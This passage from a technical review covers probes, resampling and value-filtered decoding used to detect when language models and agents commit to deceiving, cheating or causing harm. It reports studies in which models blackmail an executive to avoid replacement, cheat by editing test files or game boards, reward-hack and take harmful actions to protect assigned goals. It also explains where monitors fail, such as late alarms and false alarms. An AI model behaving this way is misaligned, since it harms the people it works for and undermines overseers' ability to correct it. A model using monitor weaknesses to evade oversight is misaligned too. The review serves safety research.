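The 58.0 percent figure is weaker evidence than these two tests. Li and colleagues' description of the category could also cover steps where the text has already stated the answer but the readout stays low. In 85 percent of these events, the readout had not settled on the answer two or more steps before the text stated it. The readout also tracks only the correct answer, so it cannot show when a model commits to a wrong one. A harm monitor needs to track the outcome the model is heading for, whether or not it is correct.

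The studies' findings conflict on where early commitment is most common. *Reasoning Theater* found the largest gap between hidden states and text on easy questions. Li and colleagues found the lowest agreement where reasoning improved accuracy most, with a correlation of −0.42, though one planning benchmark strongly influenced this result.

### Tracking a choice between two answers

Zhang and colleagues avoided both trained probes and a dependence on the correct answer. Their model, Qwen3-4B, had to fill in a five-line template and end with a verdict of yes or no. In most versions, the question was whether the sum of four numbers was even. At each token, they calculated how likely the model was to write each verdict next:

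δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

δ is positive when the model is more likely to write yes than no, and negative when the reverse is true. It depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it can be large even when the model is unlikely to write either verdict yet. For example, if the probabilities of yes and no are 0.0074 and 0.0010, δ is 2.0, which corresponds to an 88 percent chance of yes if those are the only two options. Zhang and colleagues counted the model as committed only if δ was at least 2 in either direction, with no later switch.

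This is closer to a forced-exit probability than to a continuation probability. The model always chose its most likely next token, so the outcome of each run was already fixed at the first token. δ shows when that outcome became the model's more likely verdict if it had to answer immediately.

The measure followed the model's choice even when it was wrong, as a harm monitor would need to. In a version that compared two sums, eight runs settled on a wrong verdict an average of 18.6 tokens before stating it. But the average lead of 17 to 31 tokens depended on the template. In a replication with stricter formatting, it fell to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens on the even-number tasks and 13.7 on the comparison. On the even-number tasks, the line before the verdict states whether the total is even or odd, so a lead of three or four tokens may mean only that the model had already written the answer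 in another form.

The definition also requires a finished response. Zhang and colleagues tried a live rule that stopped once δ reached 2 and the last three readings favoured the same verdict. On the even-number tasks, it predicted the final verdict only 51 to 52 percent of the time, which is about chance. It usually stopped within the first token or so, before the model had added anything up. Rules tuned to each task were right 90 to 100 percent of the time in the stricter replication, but each applied only after a minimum share of the response was complete, ranging from 35 to 75 percent. That share is much harder to determine in ordinary reasoning than in a five-line template.

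Steering had little effect. The strongest steering moved δ by an average of 0.115, while the average distance from a tie was about 2.58, and no final verdict changed.

### Answers that are readable before any reasoning

Some answers are predictable even earlier. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small chat models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". Their probe was the average hidden state before a "yes" answer minus the average before a "no" answer.

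They also tested how much the answers depended on the reasoning by replacing it with an ellipsis in one test and with similar reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer in another. Each test used 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Answer changed without reasoning | Answer changed by misleading reasoning |
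|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging statements about sport | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The anachronism results show that a predictable answer can still change. The probe predicted the answer almost perfectly, yet misleading reasoning changed it more than half the time in every model. The models might never write such reasoning themselves, so the result doesn't show how often they change their answers on their own.

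In one of the sports results, removing Gemma 2 9B's reasoning changed its answer on 52 percent of questions, while the probe predicted the final answer with an AUROC of 0.956. The probe therefore predicted the final answer much better than the answer the model gave without reasoning did.

Cox and colleagues then steered the models along the probe's direction, which changed answers more often than steering along an equally long vector at right angles to it. The models sometimes invented a false premise to support the new answer, such as describing the footballer Lionel Messi as a basketball player, and sometimes stated true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow. The researchers kept steering while the model wrote its answer, so part of the effect may have come from changing the answer directly rather than through the reasoning. Steering only the reasoning would separate these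 explanations, but they leave that test to future work.

The results were also weaker for gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model tested. Its AUROC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering hardly changed its answers. Early predictability may be less common in reasoning models, but one model is too few to establish this.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) studied one question that models often get wrong. The user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Driving is the only sensible answer because the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B still recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses, and long reasoning rarely helped.

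Jo read the hidden states with an activation oracle, a language model that other researchers had trained to answer questions about hidden states. Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 10 of the 16 responses that recommended walking and for 5 of the 6 that recommended driving. On unrelated text, it answered "walk" in only 4 of 23 cases. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that reasoning occasionally overrides it. If so, the oracle detected a tendency that the model could still overcome, and a monitor that treated this tendency as a commitment would have been wrong about 5 of the 6 driving responses. The sample is small, and the oracle was sensitive to wording. When part of the answer was already visible, it identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases if the question named both options, but in only 2 of 16 if the question was open-ended.

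### Reading the next word instead of the decision

The main objection to all these probes is that they may detect what the model is about to write rather than a decision about the answer. When a model compares several answers in its reasoning, it names them, and just before it writes a name, its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce it.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this on logic puzzles with several candidate answers. They selected responses in which the model named a wrong candidate before it first named the right one, but still answered correctly. At the token just before the wrong name, they trained two probes of the same design, one to predict the candidate the model would name next and the other to predict its final answer.

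| Model and task | Next candidate named (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, invented puzzles | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, invented puzzles | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, public logic benchmark | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) |

The figures are shares of correct predictions. Chance is higher for the next candidate because it is always a wrong answer, which leaves fewer options. The public benchmark had too few suitable responses, so its row includes positions after the model had named the right answer. In the first row, the next-candidate probe beats chance by 0.732 and the final-answer probe by 0.035. Han and colleagues call the difference, about 0.70, the emission gap.

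The final-answer probe became accurate only just before Qwen3.5-4B wrote the answer in its conclusion. Its accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the answer, about the same as chance. It rose to 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after. A monitor that looked for jumps would place the decision in the last few tokens, although the jump shows only that the answer was about to appear.

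The pattern held from layer 20 of 32 onward, not just in the last layer, where a hidden state has to supply the next token. The final-answer probe could learn, since its accuracy rose to 0.317 when the researchers added an artificial signal for the correct answer at a tenth of full strength. But it could still have missed a real signal that was weaker or took another form.

A low reading does not show that the outcome is open either. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7 percent of these puzzles, so resampling from the prompt would almost always produce the same final answer. By the definition based on continuation probability, the model was committed from the start, even though the answer could not yet be predicted with the probe. The model probably had not worked out the answer but was very likely to do so. Probes and resampling can therefore place commitment at different points even when both methods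 work correctly.

The objection may also apply to the commitment-boundary probe. In two of the three models, the probe's best version used the last layer, and the sentence at the boundary may often be where the model first writes its answer. Nobody appears to have tested that probe against the words that come next.

### A counterexample and some failed tests

Han and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen3-8B with general-knowledge multiple-choice questions, and this time the final-answer probe showed the larger gain over a fixed guess. The probes now read the whole prefix, and the comparison covered every position in the reasoning where the next option letter differed from the final answer. The final-answer probe beat a fixed guess by 0.628, and the next-letter probe beat it by 0.230.

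The final-answer probe beat the fixed guess by 0.402 even before the reasoning had mentioned any option letter, so it was not simply copying nearby text. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8 percent of the time and the correct answer 11.5 percent of the time. Part of its advantage comes from the final answer staying the same throughout a response while the next letter keeps changing. The advantage may also reflect which answer each question makes likely, so it doesn't show when the model committed to an answer.

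The reason for the reversal is unknown, because the model, task, positions and probe all changed together. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors by testing two models on both tasks, but the next-candidate probes did not train reliably on the puzzles. They rightly treat this as a failure of the method, not as evidence that the hidden states lack the information.

Their causal tests were inconclusive too. They first steered the model as it wrote its answer, when a working method should easily change the answer. Steering changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from the other steering results.

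They then replaced the whole hidden state just before the model named one candidate with the state from just before it named another. The model then named the second candidate 70.0 percent of the time, compared with 8.6 percent when the inserted state came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent without replacement. This suggests that a model can change what it mentions next without changing its conclusion. But the test was exploratory, and the researchers had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as none.

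### A control for harm probes

A deception probe has the same weakness, because a model may describe a lie without going on to tell it. In an invented version of the used-car example, the model considers a lie and rejects it. Two deception probes run on the trace, and a third probe predicts whether the next few words will describe a lie. The last column gives the true continuation probability of a deceptive reply.

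| Text just written | Coming-words probe | Deception probe A | Deception probe B | Continuation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gearbox slips when the engine is cold. | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| I could tell him | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| the car runs perfectly, | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| but he would notice on the first cold morning. | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| I will tell him about | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

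Probe A rises and falls with the upcoming words, while probe B follows the continuation probability. An alarm set at 0.5 would go off for probe A after "I could tell him", although 62% of continuations from there are honest. It would never go off for probe B. If the model had gone on to lie, both probes would have ended high, so a test set without rejected lies might not distinguish them.

Han and colleagues' method suggests a control:

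1. Collect traces from prompts that lead to both honest and deceptive replies. Include traces in which the model considers a lie and rejects it, and traces in which it considers honesty and then lies.
2. Choose positions just before the model describes a possible reply, along with some random positions.
3. Give each position two labels, one for whether the next 20 tokens describe a lie and one for whether the final reply is deceptive.
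4. Train the same kind of probe on each label, and test both on new prompts.
5. Compare each probe with its own chance level, and repeat the training with shuffled labels.
6. Before trusting a negative result, add an artificial signal to check that the probe can detect one.

As with a readout that uses only the prompt, calibration and AUROC would not reveal the problem. Suppose the test set contains 200 positions:

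| Coming words | Deceptive final reply | Honest final reply |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a lie | 80 | 20 |
| Describe the truth | 20 | 80 |

A probe that detects only the coming words could output 0.8 before a lie and 0.2 before the truth. It would be perfectly calibrated, because 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second end in deception, and its AUROC for the final reply would be 0.80. Within either group, its AUROC would be 0.50 because its output would never change. A deception probe therefore has to score above 0.50 within each group to show that it detects more than the coming words.

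Testing only the 40 positions where the coming words and the final reply disagree would penalize even a perfect value function. If every position in the first row had a 0.8 chance of deception and every position in the second a 0.2 chance, a perfect value function would give the same outputs as the word detector. It would rank every pair wrongly on those 40 positions, because the test selects cases by how they happened to end. Comparing the probe with resampled probabilities avoids this problem. With 50 continuations from just after "I could tell him", about 19 would end in deception, which would support probe B's 0.35 over probe A's 0.85.

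Merrill and Srivastava's deception traces already include resampled probabilities, so researchers would mainly need to label what the model is about to mention in each trace. No published study appears to have applied this control to a deception or refusal probe.

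## Finding where agents decide to break rules

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending emails. Its prefix includes its own reasoning and the result of every tool call, and the outcome of interest is an action, such as deleting a failing test. A run can last dozens of steps, with many points where the agent could break a rule or decide against it.

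### Why actions are harder to trace than answers

Suppose the car seller's model becomes an agent that manages listings and must never edit inspection records. If it has a 1 percent chance of editing a record at each of 60 steps, the chance that it edits at least one is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45 percent. That chance falls to 26 percent after 30 steps without an edit, and jumps to 100 percent if the agent makes one. It never passes 50 percent before an edit, even though nearly half of all runs break the rule.

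*The Troy Moment* (2026), a paper on agents facing impossible tasks, suggests that rule-breaking can also build up gradually through a series of individually plausible actions, with no identifiable decision to break a rule.

Tool results also change the probability. Suppose the agent checks whether a record is locked, and half of all records are. Its chance of making an edit might be 0.30 before the result, 0.10 if the record is locked and 0.50 if it is not. The rise to 0.50 comes from the tool result, not from anything the agent wrote.

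Resampling can hide this difference. If the record in the test environment is always unlocked, every continuation will find it unlocked, so the resampling estimate is already 0.50 before the agent has seen the result. The hidden states contain no information about the lock at that point, so a good readout would give 0.30 and would seem wrong.

### Restoring the environment

To resample a chain of thought, researchers need only its text. To resample an agent, they must also restore the files and programs it was working with. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for coding agents:

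1. Start a fresh copy of the original environment and repeat the agent's recorded commands in order.
2. After each command, compare the output and the changed files with the record, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps.
3. Discard the run if anything else differs.
4. Save a copy of the environment every five steps, or every ten after step 50.
5. Give the agent its earlier messages and let it continue from a saved copy with the steps it has left.

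This worked for 70 of 94 runs. The others printed values that change each time, so the researchers could not confirm that the restored state matched the original. The method also requires a sandbox, because some real actions, such as emailing a customer, can't be undone.

Shen and colleagues measured the chance that the agent would fix a software fault, so their results concern failure, not rule-breaking. Their main agent used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. They traced 47 failed runs, with an average of 331 continuations per run. In 17 of the 47 runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the total loss in the chance of success.

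The largest drop typically came 28 percent of the way through a run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. At that step, the agent was usually only reading something. If rule-breaking follows the same pattern, a monitor that checks only edits and other visible changes would often be late.

Reading the transcript was a poor substitute for resampling. Four OpenAI models tried to identify each run's first mistake, and only 7 of their 188 answers matched the step with the largest drop in the chance of success. The researchers tested 95 of the steps the models marked, and the chance of success did not fall at 64 of them.

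In simulations based on the measured curves, even the full resampling procedure found the exact step of the largest drop only 28 percent of the time and came within three steps 47 percent of the time. The point of no return was a more reliable measure. It is the point after which the chance of success stays below 0.15, with 95 percent confidence at each tested point, and all 47 runs had one.

A similar test for rare harms would take many more continuations. By the same formula, showing that the chance of a violation is below 1 percent takes 268 continuations from a single point without a violation.

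The step limit also affects the results. About 31 percent of continuations ran out of steps. When the researchers restored the full allowance in ten runs, the largest drop stayed within three steps of its earlier position in only six of them. An agent's chance of breaking a rule could also fall just because the agent is running out of steps.

### Resampling agents that cheat or blackmail

In *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models*, Gerson Kroiz, Aditya Singh and colleagues (2026) resampled agents that could cheat at a large version of noughts and crosses. The agent gained ten points for a win and lost one for a loss or draw. It could buy hints or cheat, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The researchers divided the number of runs in which the agent took a hint by the number in which it either took a hint or cheated.

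Researchers chose two runs in which OpenAI's o3 cheated and two in which it took a hint, then sampled 20 continuations before and after each action. In both cheating runs, the largest shift toward cheating came when o3 tried to read its opponent's source code. In the other two, the largest shift toward taking a hint came when o3 started the practice game instead. The attempt to read the code always failed, so o3 could not have learned a new way to cheat from it.

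The evidence is moderate, as the researchers say. In one run, the share of hints rose from about 0.5 to 0.8. With 20 continuations at each point, that is a rise of only about two standard errors. But the pattern was consistent across four runs, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The same method gave no clear pattern for GPT-5. In one run, the apparent turning point was an action that bypassed the charge for hints, but GPT-5 did not repeat it in any of 20 new samples. At another point, one of 20 continuations used a hint, one cheated, and 18 did neither. Only the first two counted toward the measure, so the resulting share was 0.5.

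Kroiz and colleagues could not resume a closed model's reasoning partway through, so they treated each action and the reasoning before it as one unit. A decision might fall anywhere within that unit.

Resampling is simpler when the whole scenario fits in one prompt. In their blackmail experiment, Macar and colleagues gave four open reasoning models company emails showing that the model would soon be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. For each model, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations at each sentence.

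A model may repeat an idea that has been removed, so the researchers resampled until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace. Statements about self-preservation stayed out after about one to four attempts and barely affected the outcome. Sentences in which the model planned what to do had larger effects. This is some evidence that blackmail depends more on forming a plan than on stating a motive. But the model received no tool results between its reasoning and its final action, so the experiment cannot show how an agent's course changes as it learns more.

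### What follows a choice already written

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tested whether a model's written choice determines the action that follows. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts in which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could preserve its goal only by causing the harm.

The model first chose harm or refusal with a single sampled token, or the researchers inserted the token themselves. They then told the model to act, and it had to call either a tool that carried out the harm or one that declined. Each conflict had ten versions, with five actions per version, for a total of 12,600 actions.

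The model took the harmful action after 98.1 percent of inserted harmful choices and 3.4 percent of inserted refusals. If w is the model's own probability of choosing harm, the probability of harmful action is therefore about:

P(harm) = 0.034 + 0.947w

When w is 0.5, the probability is 0.51 before the model writes its choice and either 0.98 or 0.03 afterward, a clear jump. But in 62 conflicts the model's probability of choosing harm was near 0, and in 135 it was near 1. For most conflicts, then, the prompt had nearly settled the outcome before the model wrote its choice.

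Refusals still matter when harmful choices are rare. If w is 0.01, the formula gives a 4.3 percent chance of harm, and about three quarters of that comes from cases where the model wrote a refusal. This estimate assumes that the 3.4 percent applies equally to such conflicts, but it shows why a monitor should check actions as well as stated choices.

Inserting the token is a fair way to measure what follows it, because the model continues the same way whether or not it wrote the token itself. But the model wrote no reasoning before the choice, so the experiment cannot show how reasoning would have affected that choice. The model also had only two options and acted immediately after choosing. An agent with more time and tools might reconsider, find an alternative or never reach the decision.

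Jaipersaud and Creager limit their claim to this setting, and their other experiments show how much the setting matters. They put 94 of the conflicts into simulated mailboxes and ran 1,880 trials of each type.

| Information at the start | Runs ending in harm |
|---|---|
| Relevant messages open, with a statement that only the harmful action preserves the goal | 45.3% |
| Relevant messages open | 25.4% |
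| No messages open | 2.8% |

In 84 percent of the runs with no messages open, the agents neither caused the harm nor refused, so the 2.8 percent harm rate does not show that they usually refused. Among runs that ended in harm or refusal, about 18 percent were harmful. A readout that predicts only harm would give a low number without distinguishing refusal from failure to finish, so predicting the three outcomes separately would be more informative.

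The labels add some uncertainty. An author agreed with the judge's label on 25 of 30 runs, and that much disagreement could affect an estimate as low as 2.8 percent. The judge also labelled each run by how it ended, so a run where the agent attempted harm and then refused counted as a refusal. An overseer who wants to prevent such attempts would need a different label.

### A blackmail decision that was readable only late

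An experiment on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, probed the model's hidden states for the decision to blackmail. The scenario was much like the one above, and the model chose blackmail in about two thirds of runs. Every run used the same prompt, so differences between prompts could not help a probe predict blackmail.

The experimenter trained probes on all 48 layers, using 83 runs that ended in blackmail and a matched set of runs that did not. When the model first noticed that it could use the affair as leverage, no probe detectably predicted the outcome. Just before the model acted, the best probe had an AUROC of about 0.74.

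The early result is weak evidence that the model was undecided. With about 180 evenly split examples, the AUROC of a probe that finds no signal has a standard error of about 0.043. After a strict correction for testing 48 layers, a probe would need to score about 0.63 to count as a detection. If the true AUROC were 0.60, the result at any one layer would fall short of this about four times in five. Neighbouring layers contain similar information, so the real threshold was probably a little lower. A probe trained on so few examples can also easily miss a signal in hidden states that contain thousands of numbers.

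Even a true AUROC of 0.5 could have two explanations. Every run might still have had a two-thirds chance of blackmail, in which case there was no difference for a probe to find. Or some runs might already have been close to blackmail, with the difference stored in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Resampling from the point where the model identified its leverage would distinguish between them.

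The late result is also limited because the model may have written out its plan by the end of its reasoning, so someone reading the text might predict the action at least as well as the probe. The probe could also be detecting the words of the coming email.

Adding or subtracting the probe's direction barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. A direction built from pairs of calm and desperate sentences had more effect. Steering one way along it lowered the rate from 67 to 13 percent, and steering the other way raised it to 80 percent. With 15 to 20 runs per condition, chance could easily explain the increase but not the decrease, which is much too large.

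### Reading activations while a model cheats

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) had already reported a similar signal in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers built a "desperate" direction from stories the model wrote about that emotion. In one example, activity along this direction spiked as the model considered how little time it had and decided on blackmail. On an impossible coding task, it rose after each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheat had passed the tests.

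This timing looks promising for a monitor, but the signal also rose when the model read desperate emails from other people. According to Anthropic, such directions mainly reflect the emotional content of the current or upcoming text. So a spike could mean the model is about to write about desperation, whether or not it then breaks a rule.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test on coding agents in *HACKTRACE*. They collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B wrote and revised code over up to three turns. Their prompts openly permitted shortcuts such as rewriting the tests, because the model took shortcuts in only 0.9 percent of runs under a neutral prompt. They labelled every attempted shortcut, including those that failed. This mattered because detectors trained only on successful cheating often ranked attempts below honest work.

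The detector scores each token from its hidden states and averages the eight highest scores so far. Comparing runs on the same programming problem prevents the detector from relying on which problems invite cheating. The AUROC was 0.949 three quarters of the way through the last turn and 0.987 at the end. In the version where the agent could not edit the tests, the AUROC was 0.716 after a quarter of the turn.

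These figures do not show that the detector warned before the agent acted. Three quarters of the way through a turn, the agent may already have written the shortcut into the code, and earlier turns may contain one too. The researchers did not measure the time between a detection and the start of a shortcut. Their scoring rule also cannot show an agent abandoning a shortcut, because it averages the eight highest scores so far, and that average cannot fall as more tokens arrive.

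Another study found that the timing of the signal depends on the model. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three small models on examples of cheating and applied a classifier to their hidden states as they reasoned. The signal was high early and then declined in Llama, but rose late in Qwen. These models were not agents. Every token in a response also had the same training label, based only on whether the response came from a model trained to cheat or from a control, so the classifier was not trained to identify when a response turned toward cheating.

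### The missing value reading

No published study appears to have tested a value head on agents as they break rules. The closest work is *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), which uses probes to track a model's predictions of whether a solution will earn the flawed reward used in its training. It shows the model a fixed solution and reads the hidden state before the model gives its assessment. This can reveal how these predictions change over training, but not how they change during an agent's run.

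Researchers could test this directly by combining the restored environments of Shen and colleagues with tasks that give agents a way to cheat. The value head would have to predict a recorded violation instead of task success, and researchers would need its estimates before and after each tool result. The head should also receive the number of steps remaining, because two agents with identical messages can have different chances of breaking a rule if one has 50 steps left and the other has two.

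## Acting on a reading: stopping, filtering and steering

When a readout indicates danger, an overseer can flag the text for review, stop the model, return to an earlier prefix, filter the next tokens or steer the hidden states. A false alarm does much more harm with some of these responses than with others, and some responses work only if the alarm comes before the model commits to a harmful output.

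| Response | Accuracy needed | Warning time needed | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag for review | Low, if reviewers can handle the false alarms | None, unless the review has to prevent the harm | Little, apart from the review |
| Stop the model | High, since each false alarm ends a harmless task | Before the harmful text or action goes out | Almost none |
| Return and resample | Moderate, since a false alarm usually costs only a retry | Before any action that cannot be undone | A new continuation and, for agents, a restored environment |
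| Filter next tokens | Good enough to compare possible next tokens | While safe continuations are still likely | A score for every token, and more candidates after a rejection |
| Steer | A direction that changes behaviour as well as the readout | While the outcome can still change | Little |

Suppose an alarm goes off after sentence 4 of the used-car example, when the chance of a deceptive reply is 0.80. Deleting that sentence and continuing from sentence 3 brings the chance back to 0.25. This helps only because the model had not yet committed at sentence 3. If the prompt alone had made the chance of deception 0.90, starting again would leave it at 0.90. When an alarm is late, more sentences have to be deleted. The commitment-boundary probe for Qwen3-14B had a median delay of about 11 sentences in a trace of 60, so deleting only the latest sentence would usually not undo the commitment.

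How a system runs its monitor also affects which responses are possible. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that runs probes while a model serves users. An inline probe can end a request before the model generates the next token. An asynchronous probe adds no delay, but its alarm may come after the user has seen the text or the agent has acted. Operators must also decide whether generation continues or stops when an inline probe does not respond in time.

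### Filtering tokens by value

Einbinder and colleagues developed a method called value-filtered decoding, which uses a value head to choose tokens. Their value is the probability that the finished response will be safe, so a low value signals danger. The method sets a threshold c and repeats these steps for each token:

1. Sample a token from the model as usual.
2. Add it to the prefix and estimate the value.
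3. Keep the token if the value is at least c.
4. Otherwise, sample up to 39 more candidates and keep the first that passes.
5. If none passes, keep the candidate with the highest value.

Without the limit on candidates, this gives each token y after prefix s the probability:

π_c(y | s) = π(y | s) / Z if V(s, y) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Here π is the original model's probability and Z is the total probability of the tokens that pass. The filter removes the tokens below c and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

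Several earlier methods instead multiply each token's probability by an exponential function of its value:

π_g(y | s) ∝ π(y | s) × exp(λV(s, y))

A larger λ gives more weight to safe tokens. This formula changes the probabilities whenever the values differ, even if every option is quite safe.

The next table compares the two methods after sentence 3 of the car example, treating each thought as a single token. The filter uses c = 0.3 and the reweighting uses λ = 2.

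| Next thought | Chance of an honest reply | Original model | Filter | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan to hide the gearbox fault | 0.20 | 20% | 0% | 6% |
| A neutral remark | 0.80 | 30% | 37.5% | 29% |
| A turn toward telling the buyer | 0.94 | 50% | 62.5% | 65% |
| Resulting chance of deception | | 25% | 11% | 14% |

The last row assumes that the model continues normally after this thought. If the plan to hide the fault had not been an option, the filter would have changed nothing, but reweighting would still have shifted probability from the neutral remark to the third thought.

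### A limit on disturbing safe responses

Filtering can change a response that would have been safe anyway, which may make it less helpful or less coherent. Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on how often this happens. If p is the original model's chance of responding safely to a prompt, the share of safe responses that the filter disturbs is at most:

c / (1 − c) × E[(1 − p) / p]

The expectation is an average over safe responses. When p is 0.9 for every prompt, the limit is about 1.2 percent for c = 0.1 and 4.8 percent for c = 0.3.

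The earlier false-alarm limit of one in nine applies when p = 0.9 and c = 0.5, and the same counting gives the limit for c = 0.1. Of 1,000 responses, 100 are harmful. Of the responses whose value ever falls below 0.1, fewer than a tenth end safely, so this group includes at most 11 of the 900 safe responses, or 1.2 percent.

The general proof uses a ratio:

S = (1 − V) / V × p / (1 − p)

By Bayes' rule, S is the probability of the text so far among harmful responses divided by its probability among safe ones. It starts at 1. Averaging S over safe responses means multiplying each text's ratio by its probability among safe responses, which leaves its probability among harmful ones, and then adding the results. These probabilities add up to 1, so the average stays at 1 throughout the response, although V tends to rise along safe responses.

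By Ville's inequality, a non-negative process of this kind has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k. For the value to fall from 0.9 to 0.1, the odds of harm must rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81, so the limit is 1/81, again 1.2 percent. This limit applies to the whole response, however many tokens the filter checks.

Risky prompts have much weaker limits:

| Chance of a safe response, p | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 |
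|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 0.90 | 1.2% | 4.8% | 11.1% |
| 0.50 | 11.1% | 42.9% | 100% |

A low threshold also provides little protection. If the values are exact and some token always passes, filtering never makes a prompt's responses less safe on average, and after every token the filtered model's chance of ending safely is at least the threshold c. For c = 0.1, that guarantees only a 10 percent chance. Raising c to 0.9 would guarantee 90 percent, but for a prompt with p = 0.9, the upper limit on the share of safe responses that filtering disturbs would then be 100 percent.

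### Calibrating a learned value

The proof requires the true value. If a value head outputs 0.08 at prefixes from which 60 percent of continuations are safe, most of the responses the method disturbs there would have been safe. Einbinder and colleagues' value head had an average calibration error of 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the part of the response, so the formula could not guarantee its error rate.

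They restore control with held-out data. They generate responses without filtering, keep the safe ones and record the lowest estimated value in each. The filter would have disturbed a response only if its minimum was below the threshold. For n safe responses and a target rate α, they choose the highest threshold that leaves at most (n + 1)α − 1 minima, rounded down, below it. With 860 safe responses and a target of 5 percent, at most 42 minima can be below the threshold.

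This procedure limits the average rate of disturbance no matter how inaccurate the value head is, but a poor value head requires a lower threshold, which prevents less harm. The guarantee requires new safe responses to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, so a change of model, users or attack method could invalidate the guarantee.

### What the filter achieved

Einbinder and colleagues tested the method on three small models and three sets of prompts. They trained a three-layer value head on 5,000 prompts, with 16 or 24 responses per prompt. The next table gives the results for HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harm. Without filtering, 84 percent of responses were harmless.

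| Target rate for disturbing safe responses | Harmless | Helpful | Responses left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% |

The measured rate of disturbance closely followed the target, so the calibration worked. The filter left many responses unchanged, while the three competing methods changed every one. Its balance of safety and helpfulness was similar to or better than theirs on two datasets, but no better on the third. When the researchers added noise to the value estimates, the filter produced more harmless responses than exponential reweighting in 14 of 15 comparisons.

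To reduce harmful responses from 16 to 6.5 percent, however, the filter had to change almost half of the safe ones. At the 5 percent target, it changed about 17 responses in 100. Without the filter, only about four of these would have been safe and the other 12 or 13 harmful. Yet the harm rate hardly moved, so most of the changed responses must still have been harmful. At this low threshold, the filter probably intervened only when few safe continuations remained.

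Accuracy figures alone would not have shown this. The value head's AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.96 in nearly every quarter of the response, on all three datasets. It was about as high in the first quarter as in the last, so much of the signal may have come from the prompt or the opening words, but the filter has to compare possible next tokens after the same prefix.

The filter also made some responses worse. In one published example, where the user asked how to manipulate people emotionally, the original response warned against it, but the filtered response went on to list tactics. The judge that labelled these responses agreed with the researchers on 91.4 percent of a balanced sample, so small differences in the harmless rate mean little.

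Generation slowed from 69 to 45 tokens per second as the target rose from 5 to 85 percent, because the filter rejected more tokens.

### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

A monitor that stops a model or alerts a person has a further problem if harmful traces are rare. Suppose 1 trace in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 80 percent of harmful traces and flags 1 percent of harmless ones. In 100,000 traces, it would produce these results:

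| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful traces | 80 | 20 |
| 99,900 harmless traces | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 80 of the 1,079 alarms, about 7 percent, are correct. For half of all alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08 percent.

An alarm that is right 7 percent of the time can still be useful for choosing what to review. Suppose a second check, which uses more compute, confirms 90 percent of the true alarms and 5 percent of the false ones. That would leave 72 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so 59 percent of the remaining alarms would be right. The second check would run on only 1.1 percent of all traces. The gain would be smaller if both checks made the same mistakes.

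Stopping the model at every alarm would interrupt about 12 harmless tasks for each harmful one. That could be worthwhile if the harm is help with a cyberattack, but probably not if it is a rude reply.

### Setting a threshold for the whole trace

The 1 percent false-alarm rate in this example applies to a whole trace. If it applied to each sentence instead, and the errors were independent, a harmless trace of 60 sentences would have a 45 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Even if the monitor caught every harmful trace, only about 0.2 percent of alarms would be for harmful traces. Scores for neighbouring sentences are usually correlated, so the false-alarm rate per trace would rise by less than this, but how much less is hard to predict.

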